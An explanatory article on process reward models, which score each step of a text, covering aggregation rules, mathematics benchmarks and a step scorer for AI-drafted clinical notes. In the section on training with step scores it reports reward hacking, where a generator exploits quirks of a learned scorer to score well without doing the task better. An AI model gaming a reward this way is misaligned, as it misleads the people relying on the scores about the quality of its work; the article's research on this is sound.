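# Process reward models and the evaluation of long structured text

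## What a process reward model is and how it scores a text

A reward model reads a text and returns a number for how good the text is. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with an answer key. No such program exists for most writing, so developers train a second model to supply the number. Developers can also use a reward model outside training, by having a language model (the generator) write several candidate texts and keeping the one that scores highest.

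A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step of a text, whereas most reward models give one score to the whole text. Researchers first developed PRMs for mathematical solutions, where a step is typically one line. They have since applied them to doctors' notes, medical reasoning and research reports, where a step may be a sentence or a paragraph and there is often no answer key.

### One score or many

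Suppose a man of 58 sees his doctor about a dry cough. He has had it for three weeks, has no fever, takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, and mentions that penicillin once gave him hives. The doctor suspects the lisinopril, which can cause a cough, switches him to 50 mg of losartan and asks him to come back in four weeks. From a recording of the visit, a language model writes this note:

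1. Man, 58, dry cough for three weeks, no fever.
2. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily for high blood pressure.
3. Cough probably due to lisinopril.
4. Stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg daily.
5. Return in four weeks.

The dose in line 2 is wrong, and the penicillin reaction is missing.

An outcome reward model (ORM) would return a single score for this note, say 0.40. A PRM would return five, say 0.98, 0.15, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and the doctor who has to sign the note would know which line to check. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, put the definition formally. A text is a sequence of $k$ steps, $S = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$, and a PRM is a function from the text to $k$ scores:

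$$\mathrm{PRM}(S) \in [0,1]^k$$

The $i$-th score represents the correctness of step $s_i$. An ORM maps $S$ to a single number in $[0,1]$.

The contrast between ORMs and PRMs took shape in work on school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an ORM to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and a PRM on human judgements of the steps. Their ORM also produced a score after every step, but it was trained with the same label on every step of a solution, correct or incorrect according to the final answer. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, an ORM does read every step. It may well learn to notice a bad one, even though its training labels don't mark where a text went wrong.

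Two parts of the definition are harder to specify for clinical notes than for mathematics. The first is $k$, which depends on where each step begins and ends. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their generator to put each step on a new line, which settled the boundaries. In the note, line 4 holds two decisions, and a designer could reasonably count it as one step or two. The second is the reference, meaning whatever a step has to agree with. Anyone who knows algebra can check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but the note alone doesn't show that 20 mg is wrong, so a scorer for notes also needs the conversation as input.

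### How a scorer learns

A discriminative PRM outputs its scores directly. Developers start from a language model, take out the part that predicts the next word, and put in a small layer that outputs one number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this and trained the number at the end of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ as

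$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task (a mathematics problem, or the recording of the visit), $s_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the model's raw output. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training requires steps with labels, $y_t = 1$ for a good step and $y_t = 0$ for a bad one, which people or automatic methods can supply. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

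$$\ell_t = -\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

A score of 0.97 adds 0.03 to the loss if the step is good and 3.5 if it is bad. Training changes the model to lower the average loss, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small ones.

In mathematics, the average usually covers only the steps up to the first wrong one. Lightman and colleagues stopped there partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and partly to save labelling costs. Lee and colleagues describe the common assumption behind such training that every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong. This makes some sense for a derivation but little for the cough note, where the wrong dose in line 2 doesn't affect whether line 5 is true.

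Many reward models learn instead from pairs of texts $u$ and $v$, in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. The loss then depends only on the difference $f(u) - f(v)$, so adding ten to every score would not change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of two responses with rewards of 3.2 and 1.7. The first response is preferred, but neither reward is a probability. Training with cross-entropy on labelled steps does produce an estimate of a probability, though the estimate can be inaccurate.

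A generative PRM writes out a check before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues split this into two stages, a written critique $z_t$ and then a score that depends on it:

$$z_t \sim p_\phi(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t}), \qquad r_t = h_\psi(x, s_{1:t}, z_t)$$

The score often comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdict words, $r_t = P(\text{yes}) / (P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no}))$. For line 2 of the note, the model might write in its critique that the patient gave his dose as 10 mg but the note has 20 mg, and its verdict would be "no".

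Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Process Reward Models That Think*. The problem is to find the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block after someone cuts a unit cube out of one corner. Their scorer recalculates the original area as 40, finds that the cut leaves it unchanged because three new faces replace the three lost ones, and marks each of the solution's four steps correct. To train the scorer, they had an existing reasoning model write many such checks and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched human labels for the same steps. They filtered by verdict and not by reasoning, and they acknowledge that some of the checks they kept may have reached the right verdict through bad reasoning.

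The written check is optional. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one generative scorer that outputs only a list of verdicts, one for each step, and another that gives a rationale before each verdict. Writing rationales takes time. Lee and colleagues timed a generative PRM at about 0.03 seconds per text and a discriminative one at 0.0005. But a person can read and dispute a rationale, which may matter more to a doctor than to a mathematician with an answer key.

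Instead of training a model to evaluate each step, one can prompt a general language model to do it. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could change such a judge's accuracy score by three or four points. Some of its outputs contained no usable verdict because the model tried to solve the problem itself or got stuck in a loop.

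### From step scores to one score

To choose between two texts one needs a single number for each. The rule that produces it is the aggregation rule, and four are common:

$$A_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad A_{\min} = \min_i r_i \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad A_{\text{last}} = r_k$$

The cough note scores 0.13, 0.15, 0.81 and 0.99 under the four rules. The wrong dose lowers the score sharply under the first two, slightly under the mean, and not at all under the last-step rule.

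The simplest use of the result is best-of-N. The generator writes $N$ candidates $S_1, \dots, S_N$, and the developer keeps the one with the highest aggregated score:

$$\hat S = \arg\max_{S_j} A\big(\mathrm{PRM}(S_j)\big)$$

Lightman and colleagues used values of $N$ as high as 1,860. In mathematics, majority voting is a strong alternative to best-of-N that needs no scorer. It picks the final answer that appears most often among the candidates, so it depends on exact matches between answers. Two notes on the same visit will hardly ever match word for word, so documents need a scorer for the selection that a simple count can partly handle in mathematics.

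The rule for combining step scores can determine which of two texts scores higher. Suppose one text has ten steps that each score 0.97, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.97 | Steps at 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.74 | 0.78 | second |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.80 | first |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.93 | first |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.80 | first |

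If the weak step of the second text came first instead of last, the last-step rule would switch sides as well.

Lightman and colleagues define the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct. If each $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier ones were, then by the chain rule the product of the $r_t$ is that probability. Ten steps with a 3% risk each are in fact slightly more likely to contain an error than three steps with risks of 1%, 1% and 20%. But a reader may not care about that difference, because no line in the first text looks doubtful, while one line in the second has a 20% chance of being false.

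The product depends heavily on length. If the first text had only seven steps at 0.97, it would also win under the product, with a score of 0.81. A report of forty paragraphs at 0.97 each would score 0.30. Lightman and colleagues mention a slight bias against solutions with more steps. One correction is to use the geometric mean, which is the $k$-th root of the product and gives the two texts 0.97 and 0.92. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for choosing among eight candidate solutions to problems with images, and found the geometric mean best or nearly best throughout.

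In mathematics, the choice of scoring rule has usually mattered little. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the average accuracies under the last-step rule and the product differed by a point or less for three small generators. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight edge for the mean but uses the minimum, on the ground that a single error invalidates a proof. That reason is sensible but specific to proofs. Candidate solutions to one problem are also probably of similar length, and many of the bad ones contain a step so poor that both the product and the minimum are very low. It is not safe to assume either of these things about reports.

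Even within mathematics there is an exception, which depends on what the step scores mean. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on judgements of whether each step is correct with PRMs trained on forecasts of how often a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer. Product and minimum worked better for the PRMs trained on judgements, but for those trained on forecasts the last step's score did significantly better across several models. A forecast made at step 7 already takes account of steps 1 to 6, so multiplying all the forecasts counts the same problem repeatedly. Uesato and colleagues labelled each step by whether all the steps so far were correct, so there too the last score can represent the whole solution.

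Both kinds of rule remain in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores when a model outputs probabilities. When the model outputs arbitrary real numbers, it takes the minimum instead, because multiplying two bad, negative scores would give a good, positive one. A generative PRM can score a solution without such a formula. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to end with a verdict on the whole solution, which was to be "yes" only if every step had passed, and used the probability of that "yes" as the score.

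### Steps toward an answer and parts of a document

The steps in a mathematical solution lead to an answer, which researchers can check against a key without reading the steps. They can therefore test a PRM by checking whether the solutions it ranks highest end in correct answers. They can also label each step automatically by having a model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

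The cough note has no final answer to compare with a key, because its five lines are themselves what the doctor wanted. Lightman and colleagues had expected that answers would no longer be easy to check in more complex domains. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) starts from this difficulty, the absence of ground-truth answers in note writing.

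The word "wrong" also means something different for a note than for a solution. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step where the information was incorrect, or after which one could no longer reach the solution without undoing that step. The first criterion applies to a note, but the second doesn't, because a note has no solution to reach. A writer who makes a slip in line 3 of a solution can notice it in line 6 and still get the right answer, which may be all the user wanted, but a false dose in a medical record stays false whatever the later lines contain.

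A PRM returns one score for each step in the text, so the penicillin allergy missing from the note gets no score. In mathematics, an omission tends to show because when a solution skips a step it needs, the next line doesn't follow or the answer comes out wrong. In the note, every other line can be true without the allergy, so a scorer that checks each line against the recording has no basis for marking any of them down.

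Aggregation makes this worse. Every score is at most 1, so if the other scores stay the same, removing a step can never lower the product or the minimum, and it raises the mean whenever the step scored below average. Removing line 2 of the note raises the product from 0.13 to 0.89. If the generator instead corrects the dose and the repaired line scores 0.97, the product is 0.87. Best-of-N using the product would therefore pick the note that leaves out what the patient was taking over the note that records it correctly.

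A designer can account for omissions, for instance by adding a step that is scored only on whether the text is complete. But someone must then decide what the document should contain, and must do so separately for clinical notes, research reports and every other kind of document. An ORM's single score can also reflect omissions, since it judges the whole text, but only if the training labels did.

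### What might carry over to another domain

People who ask whether PRMs "transfer" may have any of three things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

The most literal question is whether a trained scorer still works on kinds of text it never saw in training. Zeng and colleagues tested scorers trained on mathematics on subjects such as law and history, and found them much less useful there. Khalifa and colleagues got better results on subjects closer to mathematics. Their generative scorer, trained only on mathematics, beat discriminative ones on physics questions and on code. Physics and code have checkable answers and involve a fair amount of calculation, so these results don't show that such a scorer would work on clinical notes.

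Transferring the method is a weaker requirement than transferring a trained scorer. A developer uses the same recipe (divide the text into steps, get labels, train, aggregate) to build a new scorer for the new domain. Wang and colleagues did this for clinical notes, defining their own steps and deliberately inserting errors into good notes to create bad steps. Such success doesn't show whether a mathematics scorer can evaluate a clinical note, or how much of the original recipe remains once the designer has chosen new steps, labels and a reference.

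The remaining sense concerns the numbers themselves. A scorer is calibrated if, among the steps it scores at 0.9, nine in ten are in fact correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it by sorting the predictions into bins $b$ of similar score and comparing each bin's average score with the share that turned out right:

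$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Zero is perfect, but zero can be cheap. If 90% of all sentences in a set of notes are correct, a scorer that gives every sentence 0.9 has an ECE of zero and will never find a wrong dose.

PRM scores can be badly calibrated even within mathematics. Park and colleagues interpreted a strong open PRM's scores as the chance that a solution in progress would end correctly. For one generator, the ECE was 0.11 on a standard set of problems and 0.51 on harder competition problems. The scores were mostly too high, so a user who takes 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of success will be misled. Part of the error may come from interpreting the scores this way, since Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM to judge whether steps are correct, not to forecast success.

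Less direct evidence comes from scores for whole answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested their own company's scorer in five domains. Among answers scored above 0.9, 87% to 94% were right in mathematics, general academic questions and instruction following. Only 74% were right in code and 76% in graduate-level science, though the science figure is based on just 49 answers. They suspect that the scorer lacks the necessary information, because a model that reads code without running it cannot detect the rare input on which the code fails. Adjusting the scores with a hundred labelled examples from the new domain reduced the error for code but did not remove it.

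Park and colleagues note that best-of-N does not need calibration, since only the order of the candidates matters and any increasing transformation of the scores preserves it. This is true of each text's final score, but not of step scores that will be multiplied or averaged. If, in some new domain, steps scored 0.97 are right 99% of the time, steps scored 0.99 are right 99.5% of the time, and steps scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time, the order of the step scores is unchanged. But the products for the two texts in the table become 0.90 and 0.79, so the first text now has the higher score.

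## Mathematics: the first tests of step scoring

School mathematics suited the first experiments because a program can check the answers and most adults can check the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems for which a model gives the wrong number. Among solutions that reach the right number, the trace error rate is the share in which people found at least one wrong step.

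### Right answers, wrong steps

The basic comparison involved no reward model. One generator was trained to imitate full solutions written by people. Another was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%.

The gap in reasoning is less certain than it looks because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, depending on whether an error needed two raters' votes or only one. Still, an answer check can miss bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The generator trained on answers calculated six masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and doubled six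 to get the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues then had the imitator write 96 solutions to each problem and chose among them with a vote weighted by reward-model scores. With an ORM, trace error fell to 4.4% and final-answer error to 14.8%. With a PRM, they fell to 3.5% and 14.1%, so the advantage from step labels was small. The ORM's predictions after each step agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics. The PRM also had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from and started as a copy of the ORM, so one would expect the two to behave alike.

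The system could also use the scores to decide which problems not to answer. When the PRM version declined the 30% on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. For documents, this use may matter more than ranking, because the scores could help a person decide which drafts to read first.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, taken from the MATH collection of competition questions, and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as good, neutral or bad. The dataset, PRM800K, became the standard source of human step labels. The researchers favoured solutions that an existing PRM scored highly but whose answers were wrong, since each of these must contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. The dataset is therefore not a random sample of solutions. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that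 choosing solutions this way made each label as useful for training as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

With 1,860 candidates per problem, the PRM's choices solved 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's choices and 69.6% for majority voting. However, the PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, and the ORM on about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions, changing only the kind of label. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large PRM than when they came from checking the final answer, presumably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

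Lightman and colleagues attributed the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result to scale. In their experiments, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of answer labelling, and step labelling did better only when there were more step labels. That explanation is plausible, though the harder problems probably also favoured step labelling, since longer solutions have more steps where an error can occur.

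### Labels without labellers

Human labels on this scale are expensive, and competition mathematics needs skilled labellers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without them, provided that each problem has a known answer. Their method labels a step as follows:

1. Take a model-written solution and cut it off after step $i$.
2. Give the problem and the steps so far to a language model, the "completer", and have it finish the solution $N$ times.
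3. Compare the $N$ final answers with the answer key and count the correct ones, $c_i$.
4. Turn the count into a label.

There are two versions of the last stage. The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label records whether any of them did:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_i}{N} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_i \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c_i = 0\end{cases}$$

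Suppose a model has to work out what two adults and three children pay when a ticket costs $12 and children pay half. The answer is $42. The model writes the four steps below, with an error in the second, and a completer finishes the solution eight times after each step. The counts are invented but not unusual.

| Step | True? | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's ticket costs $6 | yes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
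| Three children pay $16 | no | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Two adults pay $24 | yes | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| $16 + $24 = $40 | yes, as a sum | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0 |

The false step gets a good hard label because three of the eight completions corrected the error. The true statement about the adults has a lower soft label than the false one about the children because the completer is less likely to correct the error by that point. The only step with a bad hard label is a correct addition.

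These labels measure the chance of success from a given point. If the completer succeeds with probability $q$, the soft label is an estimate of $q$, and the chance of a good hard label is

$$P(y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, this probability is 57%. It is the same whether $q$ is low because the step is false or because the step is true and the rest of the problem is hard. Running more completions gives a better estimate of $q$, but it also makes a good hard label more likely for any false step that a completion can recover from. With 64 completions, the probability rises to 99.9%.

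Wang and colleagues saw this in practice when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell as they added more completions. The labels in their training data were probably less accurate than 86%. That figure came from a 70-billion-parameter completer working on easy problems, whereas a model a tenth that size labelled the training set, using eight completions per step, and much of that set came from MATH.

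The scorer still improved results. In one test, it chose among 256 solutions by a strong open generator and got 47.0% of MATH problems right, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. It also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K, though Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, and their solutions came from models more like the ones they were testing. None of these results shows that the scorer could tell a true step from a false one, because the researchers defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer and then tested whether the scorer helped to find right answers.

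### Finding the wrong step

Testing step scoring directly requires solutions whose mistakes have already been marked. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such solutions from twelve generators. The task is to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the errors, and a solution was kept only if three of at most five annotators agreed. About 30% were excluded because too few agreed, which suggests how hard step labelling is even for experts in a subject with definite answers.

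Among solutions with the right final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of olympiad-level problems. A match with the answer key is therefore poor evidence of sound reasoning on the hardest problems, where such evidence is most wanted, and labels derived from the key have the same weakness.

ProcessBench scores a model by $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ is its accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. On the hardest problems, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an $F_1$ of 7.7.

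Zhang and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, compared sources of labels by training scorers from one starting model on different data. They tested each scorer on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
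| Completions (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Leaving aside the older Math-Shepherd data, the data sources ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels produced the best scorer for locating errors and the worst for picking answers. The scorers differed widely in locating errors but only slightly in picking answers, where all four did worse than majority voting (66.2%). The rankings reversed partly because, when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, a scorer that correctly marks it down loses a point in best-of-8, while one that misses the flaw gains the point.

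Some published PRMs seem to have drifted toward judging the answer alone. For four of them, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team's own large ORM picked answers almost as well as their best PRM (68.9% against 69.3%), but its $F_1$ on ProcessBench was about half as high (38.9 against 78.3). Either model would therefore suit someone who only wants the right answer, but finding the line to fix requires the PRM, and best-of-N results would not have revealed this difference.

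The remedy for noisy labels was to keep a solution only when the completions and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting scorer located errors far better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels also worked better than soft ones once the data were clean. That makes sense if the aim is to judge correctness, since a correct step in a difficult problem may have a soft label of 0.4.

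Prompted general models competed strongly with PRMs from the start. In the original ProcessBench tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, well above any PRM in either study.

Label noise remained a problem in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared several newer training methods on ProcessBench, and the Alibaba PRM of January 2025, trained on a large set of filtered labels, still scored highest overall. A scorer trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead takes its labels from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. Its comparison method still uses eight completions per step.

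ProcessBench doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction, a missing premise or a redundant step. Injected errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but the designer knows where they are. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and judged over 92% of the changes valid.

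People scored 83.8 on this test, and the best of 25 models scored 68.8. The large Alibaba PRM was close behind at 68.2, but its results varied widely by type of fault: 78.6 for confident false statements, 60.3 for missing premises and 50.4 for redundancy. The low score for redundancy is not surprising, since a redundant step is usually true and the PRM had learned to recognise false ones. The weakness on missing premises is more worrying for documents, because omissions are harder to detect there than in a proof.

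### What the scores respond to

A scorer can find errors without doing what a careful reader does. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each step of a solution into a "thought" in ordinary language and the calculation that carries it out. They trained scorers on different combinations of these parts, with labels again based on whether a line of work led to the right answer. They then used each scorer to pick the best of five candidates from a small generator at every step.

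Without a scorer, the generator solved 31.2% of MATH problems. This rose to 38.6% with a scorer given both words and calculations, 39.6% with one given only the calculations, and 37.5% with one given only the newest calculation. With a scorer that rated the next thought before any calculation had followed from it, the generator solved 31.0%. The pattern was similar when the researchers built the scorers from a different model, although there the words helped slightly on MATH.

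The models were small and the problems fairly easy, and a plan such as "now find the total" may contain little to judge. But a clinical note or a research report is mostly prose. If much of a mathematical scorer's skill lies in reading equations, that skill is of little use there.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a small open PRM choose among 16 solutions to each problem, with and without seeing the question. Accuracy across four sets of problems averaged 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution per problem with no selection. Most of the gain from using the PRM therefore remained when the question was removed.

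Xu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, and not whether it answers the question. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than deleting the question did, so the scorer does compare the question and solution when it has both. A solution also tends to restate the facts it uses, and all 16 candidates are attempts at the same question, so the question often adds little information for ranking them.

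Even the weaker reading matters for documents, because a scorer that relies mainly on internal consistency can miss a false statement that fits the text around it, such as the wrong dose in the cough note.

### Training on step scores

Uesato and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used reward models to train generators, with good results. In *Math-Shepherd*, rewards after each step raised a small generator's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an ORM's rewards raised it to 31.3%. But once the generator had improved, using the scorer to choose among its MATH solutions gave 41.1% accuracy, slightly below the 42.3% from majority voting. Wang and colleagues thought the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

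*Math-Shepherd*'s first author did that work as an intern at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its paper on R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could compute, such as whether the final answer was right. The paper lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned reward leads to reward hacking, in which the generator finds ways to score well without doing the task better, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes extra resources.

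The evidence from ProcessBench fits the second reason, and later work supports the third. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that generators trained directly on PRM scores can exploit quirks of the scorer, and calls reliance on PRMs as the main reward problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes how often a reward arrives from whether a program can verify it. A PRM gives a reward at every step, but each reward is a model's prediction, which a generator can exploit. The paper proposes having a program check each step instead, which works only where someone can write down what a valid step looks like.

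PRMs could still be used to choose among finished texts. The R1 paper acknowledges that a PRM is good at ranking candidates and can help guide a search. Its main objection is that the gain was too small to justify the added computation in large-scale training. Selection also gives a generator less opportunity to exploit the scorer, because the generator doesn't learn from the scores. But the top-ranked of a thousand candidates may still be one that was mistakenly scored too highly.

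The other reply concerns tasks that have no answer to check. DeepSeek could do without a PRM because it had a reliable, easily computed reward. Uesato and colleagues had already proposed a rule of thumb: use outcomes for feedback when they can be measured reliably and completely, and otherwise judge the process. A clinical note has no such measure. But the rule only identifies where a step scorer would be most useful. Without an answer key, the easiest source of step labels is also missing, and DeepSeek's first two objections apply to a note at least as much as to a proof.

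Recent work often uses PRM scores for purposes other than the main reward. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, the generator rewrites a solution starting from the step the PRM scores lowest. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason. The PRM's scores guide a search for better and worse lines of reasoning, and the generator then learns from them. A step in such a system can be logically valid but misreport the passage it relies on, so the PRM has to check both the step's logic and whether it matches the retrieved text.

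## Clinical notes: how a step scorer was built without an answer key

An ambient scribe writes notes like the one about the cough. Software records and transcribes a visit, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. The doctor still needs to read the note before signing it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026), a summary of a trial by Lukac and colleagues, reports that two scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

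Wang and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois (not the group behind *Math-Shepherd*) built a PRM to check such drafts and published it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. A note has no final answer, so they could not label steps as *Math-Shepherd* did. Instead, they took notes they assumed to be good, inserted mistakes, and labelled every step they had spoiled as bad. *PRMBench* used much the same method to test mathematical scorers, but Wang and colleagues also used it to produce their training data.

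### Which part of the note

An American clinic note usually has a "Subjective" part for what the patient reports, an "Objective" part for examination findings and test results, and an "Assessment and Plan" for what the doctor thinks is wrong and what happens next. The PRM scores only the Assessment and Plan, for reasons given in an earlier version of the same paper, *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). This part takes the most time to write and holds most of the clinical reasoning. Models already write the Subjective part about as well as clinicians after some training on medical text, but their plans are noticeably worse. Much of the Objective part comes straight from the electronic record.

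These are good reasons, but the choice leaves a lot unchecked. In the cough note, the wrong dose of lisinopril and the missing penicillin allergy would normally belong in other parts of the record. Respan, a software vendor, cites figures from CREOLA, a framework that the company Tortus developed for finding errors in clinical summaries. In those figures, only 20% of the hallucinations were in the Plan. Some of the others may have been in the Assessment, but many would presumably fall outside this scorer's scope.

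### What counts as a step

An Assessment and Plan is a list of medical problems, each with a few sentences about the doctor's thinking and the treatment. Wang and colleagues turned this structure into steps as follows:

1. The name or description of each problem is a step, because insurers and medical coders rely on the problem list.
2. Each sentence under a problem is a step.
3. After the last sentence of each problem comes a step for whether that problem is complete.
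4. After the last problem comes a step for whether the whole note is complete.
5. A final step stands for the overall quality of the note.

Follow-up instructions count as a problem of their own. A note with $p$ problems and $m$ sentences therefore has

$$k = 2p + m + 2$$

steps. Suppose the plan for the cough has one medical problem with three sentences (the symptoms, stopping lisinopril, starting losartan) and a follow-up instruction with one. Then $p = 2$, $m = 4$ and the note gets ten scores, only four of them for sentences.

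Wang and colleagues added the completeness steps, which score omissions separately, to stop the scorer from favouring short, incomplete notes.

Whether that works under the product rule depends on the numbers. Let $r$ be the score of some sentence, and let $C$ be the product of all the completeness and overall-quality scores while the sentence is there. If the sentence goes, that product becomes $C'$. Provided the other scores stay the same, the omission lowers the note's score only when

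$$C' < r\,C$$

For a correct sentence with $r = 0.97$, a small drop in the completeness scores is enough to make the note score lower without the sentence. For a false sentence with $r = 0.02$, the completeness scores would have to fall by a factor of fifty, so the note will usually score higher without it. That seems right if the choice is between a false sentence and no sentence. The best note is still the one that gets the sentence right, since it loses nothing on correctness or completeness.

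Even so, a completeness step's score suggests only that something is missing, so the doctor has to go back to the conversation to find out what. In training, a problem that lacks one item gets the same bad label as one that lacks four. Also, nothing in the design marks a note down for padding, though padding may be the more common fault in practice. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a quality improvement study in which scribes modestly cut the median time doctors spent on documentation while the notes grew longer. The product rule does penalise length a little, but it penalises a useful extra sentence as much as a useless one.

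### Spoiling good notes

The team asked clinical experts to review model-written notes and settled on three common kinds of error. They then gave Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 a conversation and its good note, and asked for ten errors of one kind at a time. For each error, the model supplied the original text, the altered text and a description of the change. The physicians on the team inspected the results and adjusted the prompts. For the remaining kind, incompleteness, a program deleted steps or whole problems at random.

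| Error type | How the team produced it | Average per flawed note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual inaccuracy | Change a detail of something the speakers discussed, such as "left" to "right" or a drug's name | 1.16 |
| Hallucination | Add a major invented symptom, test, diagnosis or treatment | 1.18 |
| Unhelpfulness | Rewrite a sentence to be vague or confusing, without its important details | 1.19 |
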